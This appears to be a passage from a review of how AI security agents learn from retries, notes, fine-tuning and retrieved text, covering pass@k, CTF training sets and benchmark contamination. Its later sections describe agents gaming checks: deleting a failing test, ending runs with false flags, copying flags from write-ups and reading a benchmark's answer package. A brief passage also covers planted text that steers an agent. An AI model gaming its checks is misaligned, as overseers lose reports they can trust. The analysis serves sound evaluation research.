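An agent can also start over. In plain retrying, the scaffolding restores the original program and sends the original request again, so any difference in the outcome comes from chance in the model's choice of tokens. The agent learns from a failed attempt only if something from that attempt enters the next one. For example, a fresh agent that receives only the label program's crash report may shorten the address on every try.

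Researchers measure the effect of retrying with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. Wei and colleagues estimate it for a task from $k_0$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded, and then average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success.

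Suppose the agent repairs the label program in 3 of 12 separate runs. Its pass@1 is then 1 − 9/12 = 25%. There are 495 ways to choose four runs from the 12, and 126 of those groups contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. A developer who runs the agent four times will probably get at least one good patch, even though the agent's chance of success on each run is still 25%.

If the true success rate were exactly 25%, four independent tries would succeed 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the time. The formula gives a higher figure because it chooses four different runs out of the 12. Averaged over many sets of 12 runs, the formula is right, while putting the observed rate into the simpler expression gives a figure that is too low. The formula becomes unreliable when $k$ is close to $k_0$. For example, any ten of these 12 runs must include a success, so pass@10 is 100%, but 12 runs are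 far too few to justify that certainty.

An average over tasks may not show how much retrying will help. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its average is 50% however many tries it gets. If it solves each task in 6 of 12 runs, its average is also 50%, but its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs drawn from the 12 succeeds, is 97%.

### Learning from a failed try

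Wei and colleagues compared plain retrying with a simple kind of learning. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open model from 2024, on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. They ran each task 12 times, normally with up to 20 rounds per run. Raising the number of tries from one to ten, or the number of rounds from 10 to 30, increased the success rate with diminishing returns. With more rounds, some agents repeated the same command, and others filled their context window.

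They describe the effect of extra tries with the curve $\exp(a k^{-b})$, which rises quickly and then levels off if $a$ is negative and $b$ is positive. (The paper gives $b$ as negative, which would make success less likely with every extra try.)

The learning condition used 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. After a failed attempt, the same model received the record of that attempt, the reason it had ended and any earlier advice. The model then wrote a short note on what to stop doing and what to try. The scaffolding added the note to the task description, cleared the agent's memory and started a new attempt. Each new attempt needed only one extra call to the model.

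Rewriting the instructions gave higher pass@k scores than plain repetition. It also did better for the same amount of computing. Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor allowed up to 33 plain attempts but at most 15 with rewriting. (Wei and colleagues also retrained the model and redesigned the agent's workflow, and the best method within this budget raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to a single unaided try.)

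The experiment does not show why the notes helped. They may have carried a lesson from one attempt to the next, or they may only have made the attempts less alike. A third condition with irrelevant advice would help separate these explanations. The evidence also comes from one model on 36 fairly easy tasks, and newer models may gain more from their own notes or need them less.

A larger study on defensive work supports the same conclusion. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Repair Experience*, gave agents known vulnerabilities to patch and up to 15 rounds of attempts at those still unfixed. A plain agent tried again without notes, while the other wrote a structured lesson after each attempt, covering the flaw, the reasons for the chosen repair, what worked or failed, general rules and possible improvements. A separate model scored the lessons, and a new lesson replaced the previous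 one for the same flaw only if it scored higher. For its next attempt, the agent received lessons about the same flaw and similar ones.

| Model | 230 flaws in JavaScript, Python and Go: plain | With lessons | 200 flaws in C: plain | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 194 | 215 | 155 | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 210 | 220 | 94 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 136 | 163 | 127 | 131 |

Repetition accounts for most of GPT-5-mini's success. It fixed 78 of the 230 flaws in a test of the first round alone, with no stored lessons. Retrying without lessons raised the total to 194, and lessons added another 21. Adding lessons raised the total cost on this set only from $174 to $194. The very large gain for Qwen3.5-Plus on the C flaws is unusual and would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

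The form of the lessons mattered too. With no examples, GPT-5-mini fixed 78 flaws in the first round. When Hu and colleagues gave it finished patches for other flaws at the start, it fixed 57, and when they gave it lessons from attempts on other flaws, it fixed 105. A patch shows the final change but not the reasoning or the failed attempts, so a model may copy a change that does not suit its own case. Three of the five models did best with five lessons, and adding more often reduced the number of repairs.

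### Why the check has to be good

Retrying is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If the developer gets four patches for the label program and can't test them, picking one at random is no better than running the agent once.

A weak check limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the check, and 50% fail it. If the agent stops at the first patch that passes, it accepts one within four tries 94% of the time. However, 40% of the accepted patches are wrong, so the chance of a correct repair is only 56%. Unlimited tries would raise it only to 60%. With a perfect check, four tries would give 76%, and more tries would keep raising it.

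Vulnerability repair often uses a weak check of this kind, testing only whether the program still crashes on the input from the bug report. That check alone would have accepted the label program's first patch, which removed the postcode. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a check misses. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, along with the crashing input and the tools to build each program. To check each patch, they first replayed that input, then tried related inputs that had also crashed the original program, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a reference repair, and ran the project's own tests.

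| Agent | Original crash gone | Related crashes also gone | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | | 45.3% |

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 only added a guard near where the program crashed. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's full score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so a larger budget helped little once the agent had a passing result on the crash. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the gap between stopping the crash and passing the later checks is probably smaller for ordinary bugs.

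Some of the 215 successes in the lessons experiment may also be superficial, because Hu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it passed the crash replay and unit tests supplied with each benchmark. A lesson drawn from a superficial repair could then make later repairs superficial too.

*P2Patch* (2026) traces the problem to using the same evidence both to guide a patch and to judge it. In its design, one agent writes a patch that blocks the known failing input, and another then looks for a different input that triggers the same flaw in the patched program. Each new input gives the first agent a failure to repair that it could not have prepared for. A small team can get part of this benefit by hiding a few tests from the agent until it reports that it has finished.

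Results in capture-the-flag challenges can be checked almost perfectly, because a flag is either right or wrong, but agents can still end a run with a wrong flag. Peng and colleagues call this flag hallucination. They report in their summary that eight of the 13 systems did it at least once, but their table lists six systems and 28 cases, counting each system once per challenge. In one challenge, several agents decoded a string on the home page, got something that looked like a flag and stopped. In other cases the scaffolding caused the error by searching the model's output for text in the format of a flag and accepting a placeholder.

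These false claims persisted with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The scaffolding errors are easier to fix, since developers can require a confirmed result before a run ends. A defensive agent needs the same rule, so that a repair counts as complete only after the build succeeds and the tests pass.

### Systems that change after a failed try

pass@k assumes that every try starts from the same place. This is true of a file on the agent's own computer or a program in a fresh copy of its folder. Wei and colleagues call such environments non-stateful. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have lasting effects. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a server may block an address that sends suspicious requests.

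For a stateful target, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt ($k = 1$). The agent with 3 successes in 12 runs then has a 25% chance instead of 75%, and it cannot use a failed attempt to rewrite its instructions and try the same system again. It can still learn within its one attempt, as the label-printing agent did when it read the failing test. On the 36 high-school challenges, the success rate of a single attempt stopped rising at about 40 rounds, although they tried up to 80.

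Account locks and address blocks are therefore useful defences against agents that rely on repetition. They do little against an agent that succeeds on its first try, and they don't protect software that an attacker can download and test in private.

Defenders face the same limits on their own live systems. An agent that installs a faulty update on a company's mail server may interrupt the company's mail, and restoring the old version won't recover messages the server rejected while the faulty one was running. But the owner can often copy the server, let the agent make several attempts on the copy and apply only the version that passes the tests. The copy has to resemble the real server closely, with the same settings and some realistic mail, or an update that works on the copy may fail on the real server.

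### Advice when there is no check

Some defensive work has no automatic check, so developers often have another model criticise the agent's answer and ask the agent to revise it. Peng and colleagues describe a system in which a reviewing model suggested the next four steps each time. The agent usually took only the first step before receiving four new suggestions, and the prompt filled up with near-identical plans.

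A study of military planning shows how a revision can make an answer worse. Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026), in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, had agents write defence plans for Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure. The agents had to decide which systems to protect first and how to organise the defending team. They built five agents, each with one more aid than the last:

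| Agent | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | A simple prompt |
| 2 | A prompt written to recommended practice |
| 3 | A searchable store of documents |
| 4 | Relevant background that the researchers placed directly in the instructions |
| 5 | A revision of agent 4's plan, based on the advice of a separate "Wargamer" tool |

Each agent ran on GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran every combination three times and kept the most complete and coherent answer from each, which left 15 plans. Three people who had led national teams in the exercise scored the plans, which the researchers also compared with the human teams' reports.

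Agent 4 did best. Its plan scored 7 out of 10 overall and 80% on whether a team could carry it out. With GPT-5, it scored 100% for its choice of what to defend. All the other agents invented some of the systems to be defended or left some out.

Agent 5 started from agent 4's plan, which had a complete list of what to protect. The Wargamer tool compared the plan with alternatives, predicted the enemy's responses and looked for weak points. When agent 5 revised the plan, it concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and dropped part of that list. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suspect that the extra text overwhelmed the model and distracted it from the original task.

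The improvement from agent 3 to agent 4 suggests that putting the relevant facts in the prompt can work better than having the agent search for them. But the study is small, and choosing the best of three answers hides how often each agent failed. The researchers also mention that results varied a great deal between runs. More information did not solve every problem. The agents proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones, and the experts rated this part of the plans poorly. There is no single correct team size, though, and the better-performing teams in the exercise were 23% smaller than average.

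Software can check parts of a defence plan, although nobody can test the plan the way they would test a patch. A structured record outside the prompt could list the systems to defend, and a short program could compare that list with each revised plan. If a revision left out a hospital network, the program would return the network's name to the agent, which could add it back before a commander read the plan.

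## Using results to retrain the model

An agent can also learn from its results through fine-tuning, which stores a lesson in the model's weights instead of including it in the next request. Nie and colleagues list both methods, along with saving trajectories between sessions, as ways that security agents improve themselves.

### How a trajectory changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good examples, such as the trajectories of successful attempts. The training software shows the model a record up to some point and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $x$ is the text that the model starts from and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens it should produce, the software adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the loss

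$$L(w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_w(y_k \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

In the record of the agent that repaired the label-printing program, one token begins the command that opens the failing test. If the model gives that token a probability of 10%, the token adds −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. Similar changes over thousands of tokens make the model more likely to act as the successful agent did.

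A model can also learn from failures through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, a verifier gives each one a reward, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same task. If two of eight repairs pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

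Self-training uses only the model's own successes, so the model also learns nothing from tasks it never solves. Researchers get around this by training on a stronger model's successes, giving hints while collecting examples, or giving partial credit. *Mastermind* (2026) gives partial credit on the CyberGym benchmark by rewarding an agent for intermediate milestones as well as the final result.

### Training on successful attempts

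Wei and colleagues tested self-training on their small 2024 model. In one run through 54 practice challenges, the agent succeeded 33 times, and they fine-tuned the model on those 33 trajectories. After five passes through the examples, the model did better on a set of 36 unseen challenges, whether it had one try or several. Those challenges came from the same high-school competition as the practice set, so the result shows transfer only to similar tasks.

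After ten passes, the model did better on a single try at the practice challenges, but with many tries it did worse on both sets because its attempts had become too alike. Suppose a repair agent has a 40% chance of fixing any fault on each try. Four tries then fix 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of faults. If longer training makes the agent always fix half of the faults and never fix the other half, its success rate on one try rises to 50%, but four tries still fix only 50%. This longer training is therefore worse for an agent that can practise on a copy of a server, though it is better for one that gets a single try on the live server.

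A team at Amazon built larger training sets in two 2025 projects. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 public capture-the-flag challenges into working exercises. Two large open models solved 274 of them at least once. The team kept at most two successful trajectories per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, which left 486 trajectories.

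The large models sometimes had a public write-up of the challenge as a hint, which raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217 across the six models tested. The team removed flags from the write-ups beforehand and the write-ups from the trajectories afterwards. Two authors read a fifth of the trajectories to check that no hint text remained. But an agent that has read a write-up may take the right step for a reason the record doesn't show, and a model trained on that record could learn to guess at the same point.

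The other project, by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, used no working exercises at all. It started from 6,188 public write-ups. One copy of a language model played the contestant, and another played the computer, inventing plausible output from the write-up and occasionally giving a small hint. This produced 9,464 trajectories. Both projects trained the same three open models and tested them on 323 challenges from three benchmarks:

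| Model size (weights) | Before training | After 486 trajectories from working exercises | After 9,464 simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Training on the CTF-Dojo trajectories raised the number of challenges the largest model solved from 71 to 103. Half of the 32 extra solutions came from the easiest benchmark, the high-school set. The conference abstract of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* gives the gain as up to 11.6 points, but the later full text gives 9.9, which matches the table. With simulated trajectories, the same model solved slightly more challenges, 108, but training took about 19 times as many examples. This suggests that a trajectory from a working system is more useful for training than a simulated one, although the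 projects also used different challenges.

Both sets of trained models are now far behind the best general ones. Later work has used much more data. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) kept 164,269 trajectories, more than 300 times as many as CTF-Dojo, after checking that each one worked when executed and auditing its evidence. One of its models scored 63.24% on CyberGym and was tenth on the leaderboard on 1 September 2026, still far below the best scores that other companies have reported.

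*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) measures how reinforcement learning changed the performance of a security model with 8 billion weights on defensive knowledge work. The model's score rose by 5.8 points on matching vulnerabilities to the type of mistake behind them and by 9.7 points on recognising attackers' techniques in reports, both kinds of task that the training data covered. On two tests of security knowledge, its score fell by 2.4 points on one and rose by 0.5 on the other. Reinforcement learning apparently helped the model apply what it knew without teaching it many new facts, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding that models often know a technique but fail to connect it with a case.

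### What training costs and where it stops working

Training costs money before the agent starts work, while notes in the prompt add to the cost of every request. Suppose a security team's guide to its log format takes 5,000 tokens, input costs $1 per million tokens, and an investigation takes 20 requests. The guide adds 10 cents to each investigation. If training the model on the format costs $600, the training recovers its cost after 6,000 investigations, provided the format doesn't change first.

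The $600 would also have to cover failed experiments. Wei and colleagues point out that anyone who trains an agent must first collect practice tasks, then try various training settings and test each result. Within their eight-hour budget, rewriting the prompt after each failure helped more than self-training. But when a system allows only one try, the agent has to do most of its learning beforehand on other tasks, which makes training more attractive.

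Training on one system may also fail to prepare an agent for another. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) compares agents on a simulated network that was not used in their training. Ordinary trained agents, which were not language models, failed when the machines had different addresses. The most successful trained agent, which learned general concepts instead of particular addresses, won 65.5% of its runs. A language model with no training on these networks did better. These results give defenders a reason to train on descriptions such as "the mail server" and put the server's current address in the prompt.

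Who can train a model also depends on access to its weights. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it and on what data, while anyone with suitable hardware can train an open model and keep the result. Zhuo and colleagues avoided using models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training trajectories, because of restrictions on using those models' outputs to train others. Defenders can also run a small open model on their own machines, which keeps incident data inside the organisation.

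### Rewriting the scaffolding and leaving the weights alone

An agent can also improve between tasks without any change to its weights if a model rewrites its scaffolding. Wei and colleagues used the same small model to design new workflows, which are the sequences of planning, reasoning and tool use that lead to an action. The model received the agent's earlier workflows and each one's score on the 54 practice challenges, then proposed a new workflow. The researchers tested it and repeated the cycle.

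The search found workflows that scored higher than the original, but scores varied a great deal during the search. It tested each workflow five times, and the plot shows the best average so far, which can only rise or stay level. If a workflow has a 60% chance of solving each of 54 challenges, its average over five runs typically varies by about three points. The best of ten equally good workflows would therefore look four or five points better than it is. A team using this method for alert triage, for example, should retest the winning workflow on alerts that were not used in the search.

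*Mastermind* uses reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes strategies, while the model that carries them out stays frozen. This lets a team train a small adviser for an agent whose weights it cannot change.

| | Text in the request | Rewritten scaffolding | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the change lasts | As long as the software sends the text | Until someone edits the scaffolding | Until someone trains the model again |
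| Main cost | More tokens in every request | Many test runs to find a better design | Collecting examples, training and testing |
| Who can make it | Anyone who can use the model | Anyone who runs their own agent | Anyone with the weights or a training service |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Restore the old version | Go back to the old weights |

### A language model that teaches a small defender

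Much research on automated defence trains small neural networks by reinforcement learning to defend a simulated company network. At each step, the defender chooses an action, such as examining a machine or restoring it from a clean copy. The simulator subtracts points for compromised machines and needless disruption. An untrained defender acts almost at random and makes many bad choices before it improves.

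In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained on security text to guide a reinforcement-learning defender early in its training. The model recommended an action at each step. The software steered the defender toward that action, and the training penalised the defender for disagreeing. This guidance gradually faded. The guided defender earned more than twice the reward of an unguided one early in training and reached a good policy about 4,500 simulated attacks sooner.

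The early advantage did not last in the team's next experiment. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) first improved the language model's instructions, which raised its average reward as a defender by about 35%. They then guided a small defender as before. Once the small defender had to learn from reward alone, its performance fell to the level of the unguided defender. None of the seven remedies they tried consistently beat the language model.

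Copying the language model's choices worked better. For 240 simulated attacks, the language model chose every action and the small network learned to predict its choices, using the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning. The team had already found better instructions for the language model, and this training moved their effect into the small network's weights. The small network has 64,910 weights, compared with the language model's 8 billion, and performed about as well. Unguided defenders, on average, never stayed ahead of it, even after 50,000 simulated attacks.

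The problem probably lies in how the small network searches for reward. The language model earned more of the simulator's reward, so a better policy was available by that measure, but training moved away from it. Tholl and colleagues suggest instead that the reward and the language model favour different ways of defending, but they measured performance by that same reward.

The method also worked reasonably well on most of nine other simulated networks, which had 4 to 12 machines. On the network with seven machines, the unguided defender overtook the copy after about 700 simulated attacks, and on several others it caught up by about 1,250. A new copy was trained for each network, so these results show that the method transfers to other networks, but not that a trained defender does.

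Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, gave the language model a much smaller role: it advised during training but never chose an action. Every ten rounds, it read summaries of recent moments when an attack had spread to a new machine and recommended a response for each machine. In later rounds, the defending agent received a bonus of at most 0.01 points for choosing a similar response at such a moment. The researchers discarded the language model after training because it would be slow in live use and add another component that defenders had to trust.

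They tested two versions of the simulation, each with one attacker that heads straight for the main server and another that sweeps through the network. These are the average scores at the end of training, where a score closer to zero is better:

| Simulation and attacker | Reinforcement learning alone | With language-model advice |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, direct | −25.9 | −22.3 |
| Version 1, sweeping | −27.7 | −9.7 |
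| Version 2, direct | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Version 2, sweeping | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advised defender also beat defenders that received a bonus calculated from a threat score. However, the language model's advice may not explain the whole advantage, because the software also gave the full bonus for restoring a machine that the latest advice did not mention if an attack had spread to it. Neither comparison separates the effect of this fixed rule from the effect of the advice. Training also stopped after about 3,000 simulated attacks, far fewer than the 50,000 in the distillation experiment, so the unguided defender might have caught up later.

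### An incident-response agent that checks its predictions

In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) combine both routes in one system that plans how to recover from an attack. They fine-tuned an open model with 14 billion weights on 50,000 examples, each pairing information about an incident with the correct assessment. The model tracks the answers to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defenders have contained the attack, saved the evidence and restored the services.

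During an incident, the agent proposes three actions, simulates the recovery after each one several times, and chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. It also predicts which security alerts will appear next. If the real alerts differ substantially, GPT-5.2 suggests another explanation of what the attacker is doing, and the agent plans again. The weights stay the same throughout the incident, and only the text describing the attack changes.

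Suppose the agent believes that a stolen password is the whole problem, so it resets the password and predicts that alerts about the mail server will stop. If the server keeps contacting an unknown address, the prediction has failed, and the agent should consider that malicious software is still running on it.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on four sets of incident data and then removed parts of the system one at a time. Each action counted as one unit of time, or two if it was unnecessary, and a failed recovery counted as 20.

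| System | Average recovery time (units) |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.3 |
| Without correction from alerts | 12.62 |
| Without planning | 16.2 |
| Without fine-tuning | 20.87 |
| Earlier fine-tuned system of the same size | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 |

Fine-tuning made the largest difference, and correction from alerts made the smallest. Gao and colleagues suspect that correction would help more in longer incidents, since most of the test cases needed only about five actions. The alert predictions were also weakest during normal activity, when alerts are false alarms with no pattern, so a mismatch is least informative then.

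Recovery was 23% faster with the agent than with the earlier fine-tuned system from *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), and 36–40% faster than with the three general models. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 23% as the largest gain over leading general models. The general models tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-5.2 both corrected the agent's plans and judged which actions were unnecessary, which may have favoured the agent. The agent needed about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, a long wait during a fast-moving attack.

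*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a related system that replaces some of the prediction with tests on a digital twin, a virtual replica of the affected network. One part of the system decides which server to recover first, and a fine-tuned model writes the commands. The model tries them on the replica before anyone runs them on the real servers, which gives the agent a verifier that incident response otherwise lacks. On a network of five servers and three types of attack, the system shortened recovery by 15.1% on average and raised the recovery rate by 33.6% compared with leading general models.

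### When a verified success is a bad example

All of these training methods treat a success as worth imitating. In CTF-Dojo, a trajectory counts as verified when it produces the right flag. Milner and colleagues object that nobody examines how the agent got the flag before the trajectory becomes training data. In their audit of 2026 models, 16.2% of recovered flags were supported by neither an observed attack nor checked reasoning.

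A shortcut can spread quickly through training. The label-program agent's first patch failed one test because it cut off postcodes. If the agent can edit the tests, it can delete that one and pass every check. Suppose it does this in 2% of its attempts, the shortcut always passes, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The team trains the model on everything that passed and repeats the process. If each new version copies the mix of successes it was trained on, and honest attempts become no better, the results are:

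| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that pass the check | Attempts that truly repair the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 28% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 72% | 80% | 9% |

The measured success rate more than doubles while the real success rate falls by two thirds. Real training would also improve the honest attempts, which would slow the spread of the shortcut. But the shortcut still becomes more common in every round as long as it passes more often than honest attempts do.

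A separate test may not reveal the harm from training on solutions that found the flag without a real attack, because it usually relies on the same kind of check. CTF-Dojo's models solved more challenges that they had not trained on, but the benchmarks counted only flags. Half of the largest model's extra solutions came from InterCode-CTF, where Milner and colleagues had to lower scores most when they required evidence of a real attack. Milner and colleagues did not train any models, however, so the harm from such examples remains unmeasured.

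The best remedy is to make the shortcut fail. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes keeping the verifier in a separate workspace and copying only the expected output, such as the edited source file, into a fresh environment to check it. For the label program, the team's own copy of the tests would run regardless of what the agent had deleted. The paper also proposes having one model look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and another repair the verifier after each discovery.

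Keeping the check separate from the agent stops the agent from tampering with it, but some bad examples would still pass, such as superficial patches and flags that the agent remembers from a public solution. CTF-Dojo guards against remembered flags in some challenges by generating a new flag for each run. In Cyber-Zero, a language model compared each trajectory with the original write-up, which checks the steps as well as the answer.

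Simple filters do not replace reading the record. Milner and colleagues tested one that checks the command that first revealed the flag. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of flags backed by an observed attack and 29.0% of unsupported flags. If 160 of 1,000 trajectories were unsupported, discarding everything it marked would remove about 280 trajectories and leave the unsupported share at about 16%.

In the full audit, language models read each record, and people decided the 127 cases, out of 1,056 recovered flags, where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. At that rate, CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories would need about 58 human decisions, which one person could make in a few days. A collection as large as the one behind *Feyospace-v1* would need about 20,000 decisions.

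## Retrieved information that is leaked, false or planted

Text that an agent retrieves can do harm in three ways. It can contain the answer to the test the agent is taking, it can be wrong for the system in question, or someone may have planted it to change what the agent does.

Suppose a company tests an alert-triage agent on last year's incidents and lets it search the internal wiki. For one alert, the search returns an analyst's closing note on that incident, which contains the verdict the agent is being tested on. For another, it returns an outdated page about a mail server that the company has replaced. For a third, it returns a page that an intruder edited with a stolen account to steer any agent that read it. The scaffolding adds each page to the prompt as an ordinary observation, and nothing in the format shows the model which kind of page it is.

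| Fault | Usual origin | Result of an automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Published solutions, files left in the test environment | Passes, because the answer is right |
| False for this case | Records of other systems, outdated pages, mistakes in the instructions | Usually fails |
| Planted text | Anyone who can write to a page, log or file that the agent reads | May pass while the agent also does something nobody asked for |

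Once retrieved text is in the prompt, later requests to the model include it too. A summary can make this worse by dropping the source. "According to a wiki page, this address belongs to the backup service" may become "this address belongs to the backup service", which gives the model no reason to check again. If the agent saves the claim in its notes, the claim can mislead it in later tasks, and if developers train on the attempt, the claim can affect the model's weights. Training on successful attempts favours leaked answers over passages that fit some other case, because such passages more often lead to a failed check.

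### Published answers to reused challenges

Leaked answers to old capture-the-flag challenges are easy to find, because players publish write-ups after a contest ends. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) measured how much this can raise an agent's score. They ran D-CIPHER, an existing agent in which a planning model hands subtasks to other models, with and without a web search tool on each of three models. In each setup, the agent had up to three attempts at each of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, the collection that CRAKEN's developers used.

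Web search raised the number of successes from 68 to 130 out of 540 pairings of a model with a challenge (12.59% to 24.07%). Lee and colleagues found 71 cases of what they call cheating in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from a public source, and in the other 8 it used a published write-up. In one run, the agent found and installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and read the answer.

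Subtracting the 71 cases from the 62 extra successes would be a mistake, because the 71 are attempts. Several may concern the same challenge, and the agent might have solved some of those challenges anyway. Search also brought back ordinary teaching material. On one challenge the agent read a general introduction to that kind of flaw and then found the flaw itself. The version without search also solved it.

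An answer can also be in the model's weights if its training data included the write-up, a problem known as data contamination. To test for this, Lee and colleagues told the plain agent to rely only on its own reasoning, not on prior knowledge of the challenge. Across two models, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They took the drop as a sign that much of the agent's success came from remembered solutions. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security knowledge, and if the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

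A cleaner way to avoid leaked answers is to use challenges that have no published solutions yet. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five contests in 2025 while the contests were still running. To avoid distorting the rankings, all the agents shared one team account, and software forwarded only the first correct answer to each challenge. Averaged over two agents (EnIGMA and D-CIPHER) and three models, the success rate was 6.3% on the 176 live challenges and 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. All six combinations did worse on the live contests, where the best one solved 17 challenges.

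Leaked answers may account for only part of this gap, because the live challenges may have been harder. The contest-rating site CTFtime gives the two groups broadly similar weights, but it rates whole contests, not single challenges. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. The reused benchmark exaggerated how good the three models were, but they ranked in the same order on both tests. All three are old, and today's models would score much higher on either test.

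Challenges from a live contest also stop being a fair test once players publish solutions. A team that tests a new model six months later therefore needs a new contest, and its scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

### When looking something up is a skill

Lee and colleagues count it as cheating when an agent relies on an earlier solution to the same challenge, but they don't object to searching itself. They point out that human players normally begin a challenge by looking up the relevant kind of flaw and similar cases, and that nobody regards this as cheating. They also reject turning search off as a remedy, because it would hide part of what an agent can do.

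Finding and using a published solution is arguably a real ability. Attackers and defenders both have the internet, and a system administrator isn't expected to work out a repair that the supplier has already published. An agent that finds the right advisory, ignores those for other versions and installs the patch correctly has done the job. A test that forbids searching measures the agent under conditions unlike those in which people would use it.

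The argument fails for a copied flag, because no one has published the route through a particular company's network. A challenge has a write-up only because hundreds of people attempted the identical system before. An agent that copies a flag has therefore shown that it can find a flag on the internet, but not how it would perform against that company.

Much of the disagreement is about which real situation the score should predict, so it helps to ask whether the retrieved text would exist in that situation. A manual would, and so would the public record of a one-day vulnerability, which is why the description was legitimate help in the 2024 experiment with 15 known flaws (see the section on target information). For a zero-day vulnerability, no description would exist. The hard cases fall in between, such as a popular product running with its default settings, for which someone has published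 a complete demonstration of the attack. The agent should be allowed to find the demonstration if the test measures how dangerous that published flaw is, but not if it measures whether the agent can discover flaws.

The final score is the same however the agent got the flag, so evaluators need a record of each run that shows where the answer came from.

### Tracing where each flag came from

The August 2026 audit by Milner and colleagues, mentioned earlier, traces flags this way for 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges. The agent was again D-CIPHER, which has a planning model and helpers, so software first merged their steps into one chronological list. For each run, the software then found where the flag first appears and whether that text came from the target, an outside source or the model's own reasoning, neither of which requires judgement.

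A language model identified the first step in each run, if any, that actually attacked the target. If the flag came from the target after such a step, the run counted as a demonstrated solution. If the flag came from the target without such a step, it counted as exposed, meaning the agent could read it without carrying out the attack that the challenge was meant to test.

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every run separately, to limit any bias toward a model of the judge's own family. Leaving out 47 unusable runs, the agents recovered 1,056 flags:

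| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target, after an observed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Agent's reasoning, which a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Target, with no observed attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory of training data, or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked by the run's own context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

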